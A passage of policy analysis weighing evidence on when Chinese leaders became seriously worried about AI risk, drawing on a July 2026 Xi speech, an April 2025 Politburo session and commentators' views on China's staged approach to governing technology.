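The July 2026 speech makes it much more likely that Chinese leaders are seriously worried about AI risk, but nearly all of the increase is in the probability that they became worried after April 2025. The probability that they were already seriously worried then hardly changes. An analyst who gives the vague statements no weight, because the sessions were about other subjects, would put the first two possibilities at about 38 per cent each, and still could not use the speech to distinguish between them.

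Several things could have changed the leaders' minds in between. Lu points to the progress of Chinese models, and Mythos and the spread of AI agents are other possible causes. Sheehan has suggested a more gradual one, based on a pattern he sees in how China governed the internet and now governs AI. The party first secures control of speech, then encourages the technology to spread through the economy, and only afterwards deals with its wider effects on society. With AI, it passed through the first stage between 2021 and 2023, and "AI Plus" belongs to the second. On that view, Chinese leaders would have begun to talk more about safety around 2026 anyway, and not necessarily because they feared catastrophe.

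Singer's comment on the April session therefore holds up better as a forecast than as an interpretation. He said that concern about AI safety was gaining momentum in China, and by mid-2026 Xi was speaking about it more directly, to both Chinese and foreign audiences. That doesn't settle whether the Politburo already feared loss of control when Zheng Nanning lectured to it. If the party published Xi's full remarks from that session and they included 失控, the estimate in the first column would have to rise sharply.
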